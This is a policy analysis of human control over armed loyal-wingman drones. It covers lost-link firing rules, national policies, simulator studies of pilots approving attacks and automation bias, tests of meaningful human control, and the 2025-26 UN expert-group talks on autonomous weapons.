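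When a drone operates within preset limits, it matters whether losing the link changes what it is allowed to do. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack Su-27s inside a marked area, with or without a link. Jamming then removes the controller's power to cancel an attack but gives the drone no new permission. Under a different rule, the drone needs approval for each shot while the link works but may attack without approval in the same area once it fails. Commanders might choose this second rule because it keeps people involved whenever possible, but an enemy jammer or a broken antenna could then switch the drone into its least supervised mode.

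A drone can defend itself by evading an attack or by shooting back. The FH-97A's chief designer, Deng Shuai, told the Chinese news site Huanqiu, in *“带刀侍卫”来了!* (2022), that it can evade attacks by itself. According to the report, it also carries flares and chaff to confuse radar. These measures pose little danger to anyone else. If the drone could also fire back, its software would have to distinguish an attack from a friendly aircraft's radar beam. Shooting down a crewed fighter would also save only the drone, whereas a pilot who shoots in self-defence may save their own life.

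Self-destruction keeps the drone's technology from the enemy and stops a runaway aircraft, as a Russian missile may have done with the Okhotnik over Ukraine. But the drone must know where it is, because its wreckage and any weapons will fall on whatever is below. Jamming that cuts the radio link may also disrupt satellite navigation, so the drone could be wrong about its position when it has to decide whether to self-destruct.

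### Approvals that expire and approvals that survive

Suppose a controller approves an attack on an enemy fighter 80 kilometres away. The drone needs another 60 seconds to meet its firing parameters, but the link fails after 20.

If the approval expires when the link is lost, the drone does not fire. The controller's system would repeatedly send a short signal to confirm the approval, and the drone's software would cancel the approval when the signals stopped. Radio links drop out briefly even without jamming, for example when a banking aircraft's own wing blocks its antenna, so designers would need a grace period during which the approval remained valid. In a ten-second grace period, the fighter could travel 2.7 kilometres while the drone still had permission to shoot.

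If an approval remains valid after the link is lost, the drone can fire 40 seconds after the last contact. The target fighter could have moved more than ten kilometres by then. The controller might have learned that it was friendly, or a commander might have ordered a ceasefire, but nobody could send the drone new instructions. Because a person chose this particular aircraft as the target, the attack does not necessarily make the drone an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition.

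That depends on the drone following the same aircraft throughout. If its radar loses the fighter for 15 seconds and then finds a similar one four kilometres away, the software has to determine whether this is the aircraft the controller approved. If it matches only the type, the drone has in effect selected a new target using its sensor and a target profile. An approval that remains in force could therefore lead to an attack within preset limits without a new human order. Designers could prevent this by having the software cancel the approval whenever the drone loses track of its target.

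An approval to attack could also expire, for example after 30 seconds or when the target stops flying towards a tanker. This would make it safer for an approval to remain valid after communication fails, but the controller would have to know how long the attack was likely to take.

If a drone's approval to attack expires when it loses its link to the controller, the enemy can cancel attacks by jamming that link. If the approval stays valid, a controller who expects jamming has a reason to approve attacks early, before the target's identity is certain.

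Some drones can hardly finish an attack without communication, whatever their software allows, because they need other aircraft's data to aim. In the Ghost Bat's missile shot of December 2025, a Super Hornet found and tracked the target. The Strategist's *Air-to-air shot a momentous step forward for the Ghost Bat*, a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the drone as "very probably controlled by datalink". If later versions find and track targets with their own sensors, only a software rule would make them stop an attack when communication fails.

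### What each country has said

No Australian official appears to have stated publicly what an armed Ghost Bat does if its custodian loses contact, and the AI policy settings do not specify it either. New Atlas reported that the drone could not release its bomb in California without its operator's authorisation, so a link failure before that point would have prevented the attack. The effect of a later failure is unclear. Army Recognition (2026) describes the design as suited to places where human control "may be limited or intermittent", but does not attribute the phrase to an official. The article is weak evidence on such details because its text credits the Super Hornet with the missile engagement while its caption shows the Ghost Bat firing.

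British policy comes closer to permitting attacks during an outage, because control through preset "operational parameters" does not need a working link. The public part of Joint Service Publication 936 leaves open whether a drone must hold fire when it loses contact. Al Carns's remark about taking the human out of the process suggests that ministers want to keep the option of letting it attack.

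The French ethics committee listed self-destruction and an order to return to base as possible ways of keeping control, but made neither compulsory. The Franco-German outline qualifies deactivation with "unless technically not feasible", which would let a jammed drone carry on within its limits. Dassault describes the Rafale's drone as "man-in-the-loop", which does not explain what the drone does when the link to its operator fails.

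In Germany, the FCAS expert panel wanted full human control "at all times and whatever the circumstances", but this is an aim, not a requirement. Airbus's promise that an operator will give the "final authorisation" should stop a drone from starting an attack while out of contact with its operator, but it does not settle whether an authorisation remains valid after the link is lost. Saab and Helsing reportedly disabled communications in tests on a Swedish Gripen, but those tests did not need a rule on firing because a pilot was on board. German or Swedish specifications may well contain a lost-link rule, but the policy papers and company statements do not.

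China's official wording is the strictest on paper. Its 2022 condition for an acceptable weapon is that people can suspend it "at any time", which, if applied literally, would make a drone stop attacking when it loses contact. No public evidence shows that China applies the condition that way. China also has not disclosed how the GJ-11 is controlled or how autonomous it is when it works with crewed aircraft, according to Báo Mới's Vietnamese report *Trung Quốc lần đầu hé lộ UAV tàng hình trợ chiến GJ-11*.

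Deng's description of the FH-97A concentrates on keeping the link alive. According to Huanqiu, the drone has a jam-resistant antenna built into its skin, a datalink that is hard to intercept, and radios that work on several frequency bands. Deng said that the drone can complete its mission if one of its two engines fails, and that the pilot would become the commander of a formation. Huanqiu's report doesn't cover what the drones can do, or are allowed to do, if the link to that commander fails. Lv and colleagues list completing the task after communications fail as one of the main challenges of teaming, and call research on unexpected events in such teams very inadequate. Their article is an academic review, so it doesn't show any solutions the air force has kept secret.

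Russia's 2024 paper to the UN treats "timely intervention and deactivation" as only one possible form of human control, so it does not require a drone to stop when it loses contact. No public Russian text appears to set out a rule for weapons that lose contact, though military regulations may contain one.

### Whether jamming will push drones to fire without a link

If a drone must hold its fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy that can jam its communications can stop it from attacking. An air force that expects jamming therefore has a reason to let the drone attack on its own when it loses contact, a problem UNIDIR raised in 2014. Its rivals then have a reason to do the same.

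The war in Ukraine is good evidence that armies will jam drones, but weaker evidence that a loyal wingman must be able to fire alone. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, describes how armies jam the link between small first-person-view drones and the people who steer them into their targets. Those drones need continuous control, while a loyal wingman flies itself and needs only occasional orders, so it loses less when the link fails. Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, which presents the view of the Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, says that even a Reaper would not crash if its satellite link were jammed, though the jamming could prevent its operators from observing the area.

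Onboard sensors are one alternative to relying on the link. The Strategist's commentary suggests later Ghost Bats could carry their own, so that they would not depend on data from crewed aircraft that "an adversary might jam". TWZ published a photograph of two Ghost Bats with infrared sensors on their noses. General Atomics says its MQ-20 drone used an infrared sensor, without radar, to track airborne threats and estimate their range, according to European Security & Defence's *Government Autonomy Starter Kit and MQ-20 Avenger Used to Support Autonomous* (2026). Such sensors would help a drone keep track of an approved target during an outage, but they do not replace a person's permission to attack. They also make it easier to remove that person from the decision, because the drone no longer needs anyone else's data to attack.

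Better links address permission more directly. The FH-97A's jam-resistant antenna is one example. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that an American test pairing an F-35 with an MQ-20 combined onboard autonomy with "resilient communications". An approval or a cancellation is a very short message, which a slow link could carry even through heavy jamming. Lv and colleagues report a method for coordinating a group of machines over a link with a bandwidth of one bit. That method is for keeping the group together, and an approval would also need a code to prove that it came from the right person. Sending the drone's sensor picture back to the controller is harder, and without it the controller would be approving a target almost blind.

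Other aircraft could relay messages around a jammer or a mountain. The FH-97A can form a network with other drones and crewed aircraft, according to Huanqiu, so a drone near the fighter might pass an order to one farther ahead. Each relay has to transmit, which may reveal its position, and the enemy can attack it. Relaying also adds delay, but this would rarely matter if the message could not get through otherwise.

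An air force could instead accept that the drone will sometimes break off. If the target is a fixed radar, this may only mean flying another sortie, and the drone could wait nearby for the link to return. Breaking off is more dangerous when the drone is defending a crewed tanker, because the attackers would reach the tanker before the controller regained contact. The drone could still jam the attackers' radars or act as a decoy, if its orders allowed that without a link. A commander could also let it fire without the controller's approval, but only in airspace closed to civilian and friendly traffic, where mistakes are less likely. This works only if the drone can still determine its position.

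## Experiments on pilots who supervise drones

A working link lets a controller approve or refuse an attack, but approval is a safeguard only if the controller has enough time and attention to judge the target. Flight trials against a known target hardly test this. Researchers can test it in a simulator by giving a pilot several drones, a stream of targets and software that is sometimes wrong.

The most relevant European work comes from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, one of the German armed forces' two universities. Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, who worked there, say control from the cockpit is worth studying partly because of jamming and partly because ethical guidelines require a human decision-maker on site.

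### Three drones and one fighter

In the doctoral thesis *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, Dudek (2025) tested a system in which the pilot gives a drone a task, such as photographing a site or attacking a radar, and software works out how to do it. German air force pilots tried it in a fighter simulator. They could assign tasks by touchscreen, by voice, or by looking at an object and pressing a button.

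In the first full trial, ten pilots with 100 to 1,956 hours in fighters each commanded three drones. They had to destroy two ballistic missile launchers and then support troops on the ground. Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot afterwards and asked about their choices. He recorded 178 cases in which pilots used the drone functions correctly, 39 in which they used them wrongly and 22 in which they overlooked or avoided a suitable function. He merged repeated uses of the same function, so these counts do not give error rates. He also designed the system and judged which uses were correct himself.

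The most common mistake was to accept a setting that the software had filled in. In 16 cases, pilots kept the default height for a reconnaissance task although it was above the clouds, so the drones could not take usable pictures. Some pilots noticed early, while others lost time. In nine more cases, the software gave the task to a different aircraft than the pilot intended, and five times it chose the pilot's own fighter. Dudek traced many of the problems to a gap between what pilots expected and what the system did. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a research survey, reports that frequent automated replanning increases the workload of people who supervise drones.

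One of the tasks, "combat air patrol", combines several actions in a single order. The drone first attacks any aircraft near its assigned position that is classified as hostile. If there are none, it investigates unidentified aircraft, and otherwise it circles. Unless the pilot must approve each shot, ordering this patrol authorizes the drone to attack within preset limits.

Six pilots rated the system after a second trial, also with three drones. They generally liked it but were lukewarm about the drones' tactics. One complained that a drone had flown within range of an air defence site to attack an enemy aircraft. The pilots also found the drones' behaviour somewhat harder to predict than to understand afterwards, which is a drawback when a pilot must approve an attack before seeing how the drone carries it out.

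The pilots thought it very important to be able to give some orders instantly, without a review step, including orders to attack air defence sites that appeared suddenly. Most also wanted to choose when to answer the drones' messages, and some said the messages interrupted the mission. But a request to approve a shot at a moving aircraft cannot wait long. In a preliminary 2022 study of ten officers and officer cadets, spoken exchanges with the drones took longer than those by screen and touch but produced fewer errors.

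Both full trials used three drones, the same number that one E-7A operator directed in the Ghost Bat trial of June 2025. They do not show how performance would change with four or six drones.

### When the software proposes the attack

Dudek's most useful experiment for understanding release authority compared two ways of helping a pilot set up an attack. Eight pilots had to choose settings that would hit the enemy objects in a group without hitting neutral ones nearby. In one mission, the software proposed settings that the pilot could change. In the other, the pilot chose first, and the software alerted the pilot if it calculated better settings. The pilot could then accept those or keep the original ones.

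Each mission had 24 targets, and Dudek made the software give a wrong answer for four of them. He warned the pilots that both systems could make mistakes and that they were responsible for the result. In the table, a "wrong attack" is one that would have hit a neutral object or missed an enemy one.

| Result | Software proposes first | Pilot chooses first, software objects |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to set up an attack | 6.3 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
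| Main targets engaged, of those that pilots could attack | 93.8% | 89.4% |
| Wrong attacks, all such targets | 4 of 160 | 5 of 160 |
| Wrong attacks when the software's answer was wrong | 1 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

Dudek expected pilots to catch more of the software's errors when they chose first, but three times they adopted its wrong answer without checking it. Some pilots also avoided work by exploiting the software's objections, which he had designed as a check on them. In eight cases, they submitted a careless answer on purpose so that the software would object and supply a better one.

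When the software proposed first, no pilot approved a wrong proposal unchanged. The few errors came from pilots who changed the proposal and misjudged the effect. With only eight pilots and a handful of errors, the difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance. Dudek's explanation is still plausible: the map showed the area that each weapon would damage, so a pilot could quickly see whether a neutral object lay inside it. Some errors occurred when a pilot had zoomed in too far to see the whole area. A pilot approving a long-range missile shot usually sees only a symbol on a display.

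The pilots rated their workload as low to medium on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about burdens such as mental demand, time pressure and effort. But their own fighter was circling automatically, much as software flew the Gripen E in Saab and Helsing's tests, so they only had to manage attacks. Their ratings therefore apply better to an operator in the back seat or aboard an E-7A than to a lone pilot in combat.

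### How often people accept wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an American experiment with many more people and a simpler task. The experiment compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could keep or change their answer.

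Automation bias is following wrong advice from a machine. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's changed to match the AI when it was wrong. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge of AI. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of a larger set of trials that includes rounds in which the AI was right.

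The comparison between cadets and the public favours military training, but it does not prove that training made the difference, because the public took part in 2022, before chatbots were widespread, and the cadets in 2025. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. That is sensible, but a weapon system in service always comes with that assurance.

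Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The paper counts 516 trials for the cadets, about as many as the design would produce if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If so, a cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected the advice. Distrust can still be fatal, and the paper gives the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

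*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in 2024, found a larger effect. In two experiments on simulated decisions to kill, participants identified a target and then received a robot's feedback, which was in fact random. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to make them hold fire than shoot. This is mildly reassuring, but the participants had formed their own view before receiving advice, and a controller whose screen already labels a contact as hostile may never do so.

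Medicine offers evidence from experienced professionals. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in about 7 per cent of cases. Under time pressure they relied more on the AI, and its errors did more damage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 doctors read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3 per cent when it was right.

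The results probably differed partly because some people could check the advice more easily than others. Dudek's pilots could see the damage area, and the West Point cadets could compare the wing with a guide, but there is no quick way to check a mammogram. How often the software had failed before probably mattered too. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Dudek's software was wrong for one target in six, which kept the pilots alert. An air force would reject a wingman that failed that often, but more reliable software would give its pilots less practice at catching mistakes.

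An AI system's explanations do not reliably help people resist its wrong advice. According to work that Kahn and colleagues cite, people resist it best when the design makes them check the advice themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The explainable-AI demonstrator planned for the Future Combat Air System would be a good place to test this on fighter pilots.

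### The Chinese simulation and its 95 per cent

In late 2024 the press reported a Chinese simulation in which a J-20 with drones beat an American F-22 stealth fighter more than 95 per cent of the time. The American defence site 19FortyFive reported that Zhang Dong, an associate professor at Northwestern Polytechnical University, led the team. It quoted the researchers as saying that their platform models the flight, sensors and missiles of real fighters.

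The figure does not mean that the J-20 is the better fighter, because the J-20 fought alongside two or three drones and the F-22 had none. EurAsian Times' *China’s J-20 ‘Defeats’ U.S. F-22 Raptor In Simulated Fight Between Stealth Fighters* reports that a J-20 alone, with eight medium-range missiles, had less than a 10 per cent chance against an F-22 with six. Two drones shifted the balance in the J-20's favour, and a third increased its advantage. The researchers gave the F-22 no drones because they wanted to find out whether wingmen make a difference. They also deliberately set the J-20's radar and stealth below the F-22's, according to UNIAN's *У Китаї придумали, як гарантовано збивати F-22 в повітряному бою*, a Ukrainian summary of the South China Morning Post's report. That makes the result more cautious in one respect, but it does not make up for the F-22's lack of wingmen. A later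 19FortyFive article called the original coverage "highly misleading".

The press accounts do not establish that pilots took part in these simulated fights, or that the model included the seconds a person would need for each decision. The drones searched for the enemy, fired and attacked from several directions, while the J-20 made the decisive strike. The paper gives the two crew members of a J-20S many duties, including combining data from satellites, radar aircraft and drones, assigning targets, and deciding quickly whether to attack or defend. If software made these decisions instantly, the 95 per cent figure measures the value of extra aircraft under a commander who never delays or makes a mistake. A realistic delay or an occasional wrong approval could lower it.

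The Chinese air force's ground simulators now include virtual wingmen and could provide evidence on real pilots, but UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training* gives no results.

### What simulators leave out

The pilots in these experiments could not die or kill anyone, and a pilot who is afraid of an approaching missile may examine a drone's request less carefully. A mission of several hours would also tire the pilot. Dudek's pilots said the simulation had too little uncertainty, showed enemy positions too precisely and made enemy fighters "too harmless". All three make targets easier to judge than in war. Real jamming could also delay a request or leave the pilot judging an old picture.

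Dudek's pilots had little or no experience of working with drones, and their preparation for the attack experiment included a 25-minute practice mission without any software errors. Pilots with months of training, including practice with faulty advice, might do better, but they might also grow complacent. A short experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Researchers have tried to combine the tasks more realistically. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (2021), participants flew a flight simulator while responding to requests from drones to judge whether a set of images contained a person. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a French simulator in which one operator uses a drone swarm to find and neutralise hostile vehicles while researchers monitor the operator's workload. One aim of such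 monitoring is to let software adapt when a person is overloaded, which could help with navigation or sensors. For weapons, this adaptation could remove the requirement for the person's approval during the busiest part of the fight, when misidentification is also likely.

### One operator, several requests

Requests to fire can queue up quickly when one operator supervises several drones. If three drones requested permission at the same moment and each decision took 6.3 seconds, the time Dudek measured for setting up a proposed attack, the third drone would wait about 19 seconds. In that time, two jets flying towards each other, each at Mach 0.9, would close by ten kilometres. At 10.6 seconds a decision, the wait would be 32 seconds and the distance 17 kilometres. These numbers are only a rough guide to air combat, because Dudek's pilots were attacking groups of objects on a map.

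The operator can clear the queue faster by checking less. The chance that an approval is wrong is roughly the chance that the software has misidentified the target multiplied by the chance that the operator misses the error. If the software misidentifies one target in 20 and the operator misses 8.3 per cent of its errors, as the cadets did, about one approval in 240 would be wrong. If the operator misses half, it would be one in 40. Better software would make fewer errors, but the operator might miss a larger share of them, because people check reliable machines less.

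Dudek suggests letting software propose the answer for frequent, unimportant decisions and making the pilot choose first for rare, important ones. In a large air battle, missile approvals would be both important and frequent. An air force could limit the number of drones that may ask one person for permission, or divide the requests among several operators. It could also let one approval cover several targets. That would shorten the queue of requests, but each added target would bring the approval closer to an order to attack within preset limits.

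## How the arrangements measure up to meaningful human control

A controller who approves several targets at once comes close to ordering an attack within preset limits. Whether that is still meaningful human control depends on the definition, and states have never agreed on one. Two defence analysts, two philosophers and the ICRC have each proposed a test specific enough to apply to a loyal wingman.

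### Three tests

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), which the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, divides meaningful human control into three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the action is lawful; and engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, well enough for people to control it effectively.

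Horowitz and Scharre based their test on how people already use weapons, which makes it fairly permissive. It has no rule about timing, so a commander who sends a drone out for an hour and a pilot who approves a single missile both count as making decisions about the use of a weapon.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. It draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to check this is to change a fact and ask whether the drone would behave differently. For example, if its commander wants to spare airliners, it should hold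 fire when a contact turns out to be one. The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the result. On this account, a drone might be under meaningful human control even with nobody watching it, and may not be if its operator approves whatever appears on a screen.

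The ICRC's position of May 2021 is closer to a draft law. It asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict well enough, and those used to target people. For all others, states would limit the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, for example to places without civilians. They would also require human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. These rules apply only to weapons that are autonomous in the ICRC's sense, so they do not cover a drone that attacks only the aircraft a person picked.

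### Four arrangements

Suppose a drone is guarding a tanker over the sea when an unknown jet approaches. If a person approves each shot as it is fired, the decision rests on information that is only seconds old but may still be poor. An operator who sees only a symbol marked hostile has not made an informed decision in Horowitz and Scharre's sense, and responsibility is hard to trace to that operator. It might instead trace to the official who accepted the identification software for service, if that official understood its error rate.

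Even under this arrangement, nobody controls what happens between a missile's launch and its impact unless the missile accepts corrections. A missile that averages one kilometre a second takes a minute to cover 60 kilometres.

If a person approves the target and the software picks the moment to attack, the controller's reasons for attacking may no longer hold by the time the drone fires. The drone can still meet the tracking condition if its software recognises that the situation has changed, or if the controller notices and cancels the attack. A short expiry time on the approval would help meet Horowitz and Scharre's test, because it limits how old the controller's information can be when the drone fires.

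When a commander sets the type of target, the area and the time beforehand, they can know a great deal about the area and the period without knowing which aircraft will appear. Whether they have enough information to ensure lawfulness, as Horowitz and Scharre require, therefore depends on how well they can predict the air traffic. Meeting the tracking condition depends mostly on the recognition software, and the ICRC's limits apply in full.

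After the link fails, nobody can update the drone when the reasons for or against an attack change, so it responds only to facts that its software can recognise. If it chooses a target within preset limits, rather than finishing an approved attack, it also does not meet the ICRC's demand for supervision and timely intervention. It could more easily meet Horowitz and Scharre's wording, because an air force could have tested the drone without a link and trained commanders to expect the failure.

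The judgements in the table are inferences from the wording of the tests.

| Arrangement | Horowitz and Scharre | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | ICRC limits of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot as it is fired | Met if the person can check the target and has time to do so | Met if the approver understands the software behind the label | Do not apply, because a person chose the target |
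| A person approves the target and the software picks the moment | Met if the wait is short or the approval expires | Met if the controller can cancel, or the drone notices what would change the controller's mind | Do not apply while the drone follows that same aircraft |
| A person sets target type, area and time beforehand | Met only if the commander can predict what will enter the area | Depends on how well the software tells targets from other aircraft | Can be met with narrow limits and a supervisor |
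| The drone attacks after losing its link | Depends on the age of the commander's information and on tests without a link | Not met for any reason the software cannot recognise | Not met for a target the drone chose; do not apply to one a person chose |

### What each country permits and what it has shown

Government statements leave more arrangements open than public trials have shown.

| Country | What its statements leave open | Closest match in public trials |
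|---|---|---|
| Australia | All four, with no published rule on firing after a lost link | Approving the target (Ghost Bat missile, 2025); probably close to approving each shot (Ghost Bat bomb, 2026) |
| Britain | All four, if human involvement suits the context | None with an armed wingman |
| France | All four, within a commander's framework | None |
| Germany | All four, within limits set beforehand | None with a wingman |
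| Sweden | All four, within limits set beforehand | Approving each shot, with simulated missiles and the pilot on board |
| China | The first three, if people can suspend the drone at any time | Approving each shot (GJ-11) |
| Russia | All four | None that shows who released the weapon |

China's entry depends on a literal reading of its 2022 paper. Airbus has not explained who, if anyone, approved its interceptor's missile shot, so the interceptor adds nothing to the German row.

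No public trial by these countries clearly shows a wingman choosing its own target within preset limits or firing without a link, but this is little evidence of what they would do in a war. The US Air Force has said that its wingmen will not fire autonomously, which is a clearer rule than any published by the seven governments in the table.

### Whether air combat is safer for civilians

One reason to tolerate more autonomy in a wingman than in a tank is that the sky contains few civilian objects. A street has houses, cars and civilians who look much like soldiers from a distance, while at 10,000 metres there are only aircraft, most of them on known routes. A fighter is also a military object by nature, and its radar, speed and shape identify it fairly well, whereas a van becomes a military target only through its use, which a sensor can hardly judge.

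Airliners also broadcast their identity. Engineers could program a drone to hold fire near any civilian transponder signal, and unlike a frightened crew, it would follow the rule every time. Software with the authority to block the shot might have saved the 290 people aboard the Iranian airliner that the crew of USS Vincennes shot down.

The main counterargument is that armed forces have shot down airliners. In 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet, and the airliner was cruising at 33,000. A drone restricted to attacking inside closed airspace would have been safe to use there only if it could measure a target's height to within about 300 metres and its commander had left some margin at the boundary.

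In 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian officials said the crew had failed to contact its command centre and fired without permission. The crew's position was much like that of a drone that has lost its link and may attack anyway.

Civilian objects in the air are few, but each may carry hundreds of people. If one shot in a thousand hit an airliner with 200 people on board, the average would be one civilian death for every five shots. The risk is also hard to measure, because an error this rare would probably not occur in a test campaign of a few dozen firings.

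Some military aircraft are based on airliners, such as Australia's E-7A Wedgetail, which an enemy would badly want to destroy. A drone hunting such aircraft could not rely on the shape of the airframe to tell them from airliners, and would need to recognise the radar on top or its emissions. An enemy might also have its aircraft transmit civilian codes, which would tempt an air force to let its drones ignore such codes.

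The argument that air combat is safer because the skies are empty holds for fighters over a closed stretch of sea. It is weaker over land with open air routes, and it does not apply when the same drone attacks the ground. The GJ-11's strike and the Ghost Bat's bomb were both aimed at surface targets, and the first version of the CA-1 Europa is a strike aircraft. A policy that allowed preset limits because air combat is safer would need to explicitly cover only air targets.

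### Whether limits set beforehand count as control over the attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places humanitarian law's main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the law relies partly on the judgement of planners. They often have better conditions for judging than a pilot, including time, intelligence staff and a lawyer to consult. The experiments on approving targets give some reason to prefer a careful decision an hour earlier to a rushed one at the last moment. Every missile leaves its user's control at some point, so the last human decision always comes before impact.

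But the same article requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. This assumes that somebody can notice. A commander who launches a drone and can no longer see or reach it has given up the means of complying. A defender of preset limits could answer that the drone's software can detect such cases and hold fire, but the expert group's draft places the obligations of humanitarian law on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". People would then have to ensure in advance that the software cancels in the right cases, and would be responsible if it did not.

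Much of the disagreement is about what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify where one ends and the next begins. If a two-hour patrol with eight missiles is a single attack, the commander decided on it by setting the patrol's limits. But if each launch is a separate attack, the commander decided on none of them individually, because nobody had identified the eight target aircraft when the drone took off. The campaign group Article 36 demands control over *individual* attacks, which rules out treating the whole patrol as one attack.

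Setting limits seems to count as control over an attack to the extent that the person setting them can foresee what the drone will hit. If the drone has one missile and ten minutes in a closed area of sea where radar shows a single group of enemy fighters, the commander can almost name the target. If it has eight missiles and two hours along an open border, the commander has decided only to send it. In 2021 the ICRC similarly tied its limits on duration, area and scale to human judgement about a specific attack. None of the governments compared here has published figures for any of these limits, so their acceptance of control through preset limits could cover either case.

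### What the expert group agreed

The December 2025 draft from the CCW expert group (the GGE on LAWS) would have governments regulate the use of preset limits without banning it. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

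The passage on deactivation matters most when a drone loses its link. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A jammed drone that switched off its own weapons after five minutes could therefore comply, though it might fire at any time before then. The passage is stricter than the Franco-German outline of 2021 and looser than China's condition for an acceptable weapon. Because the wording is "should", a state that ignored the passage would not break a rule even if a later instrument copied the text.

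The draft also addresses two weaknesses of operator approval. It calls on states to take steps against automation bias and to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A software update that removed the approval step would surely be such a modification.

The draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than "meaningful human control". Campaigners noticed the change, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a side event at the September 2026 session whose title ended with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". Britain has reason to be content with the new wording, since its own policy refers to "context-appropriate" involvement. The draft adds the word "control", which the British phrase lacks, but does not define it.

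The outcome of that last session was in doubt until its final day. Reuters reported that the United States and Russia might prevent agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The group nevertheless adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript of a meeting the following week.

Shortly before the end, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. According to an automatic UN transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had rejected versions based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under this definition, a wingman with one setting that requires approval and another that does not would seem to count as an autonomous weapon in either setting. Britain objected to capability-based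 definitions for this reason in 2024 but did not block the report.

In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A class of targets within which the system chooses for itself is not such a group, and does not take a weapon out of the definition.

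This separates two of the four arrangements. A controller who points to four fighters flying together and lets the drone choose which to shoot is apparently still approving a target, while one who orders an attack on any fighter of that type is setting limits beforehand. The distinction is sensible but will be hard to enforce in the air, because formations split up and other aircraft join them.

Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. No one contradicted this in that part of the transcript. The draft supports Turkey's reading because several of its measures apply before the mission.

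The ICRC (2026) wanted any binding instrument to go further. Its working paper for the session proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting the rest to objects that are military objectives by nature. The ban would probably not affect a wingman that attacks crewed fighters, because its sensors search for aircraft rather than people. The restriction would matter for ground strikes, because an air defence radar is a military objective by nature, while a bridge or a civilian airport becomes one only through its use or location.

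### The November 2026 conference and the votes in New York

The expert group's report went to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva for a week and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). None of the countries in the table above joined that proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations.

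Support for binding rules was broad. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. A year earlier, 42 states had delivered a similar statement, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). However, the convention's parties decide by consensus, so majority support carries little weight.

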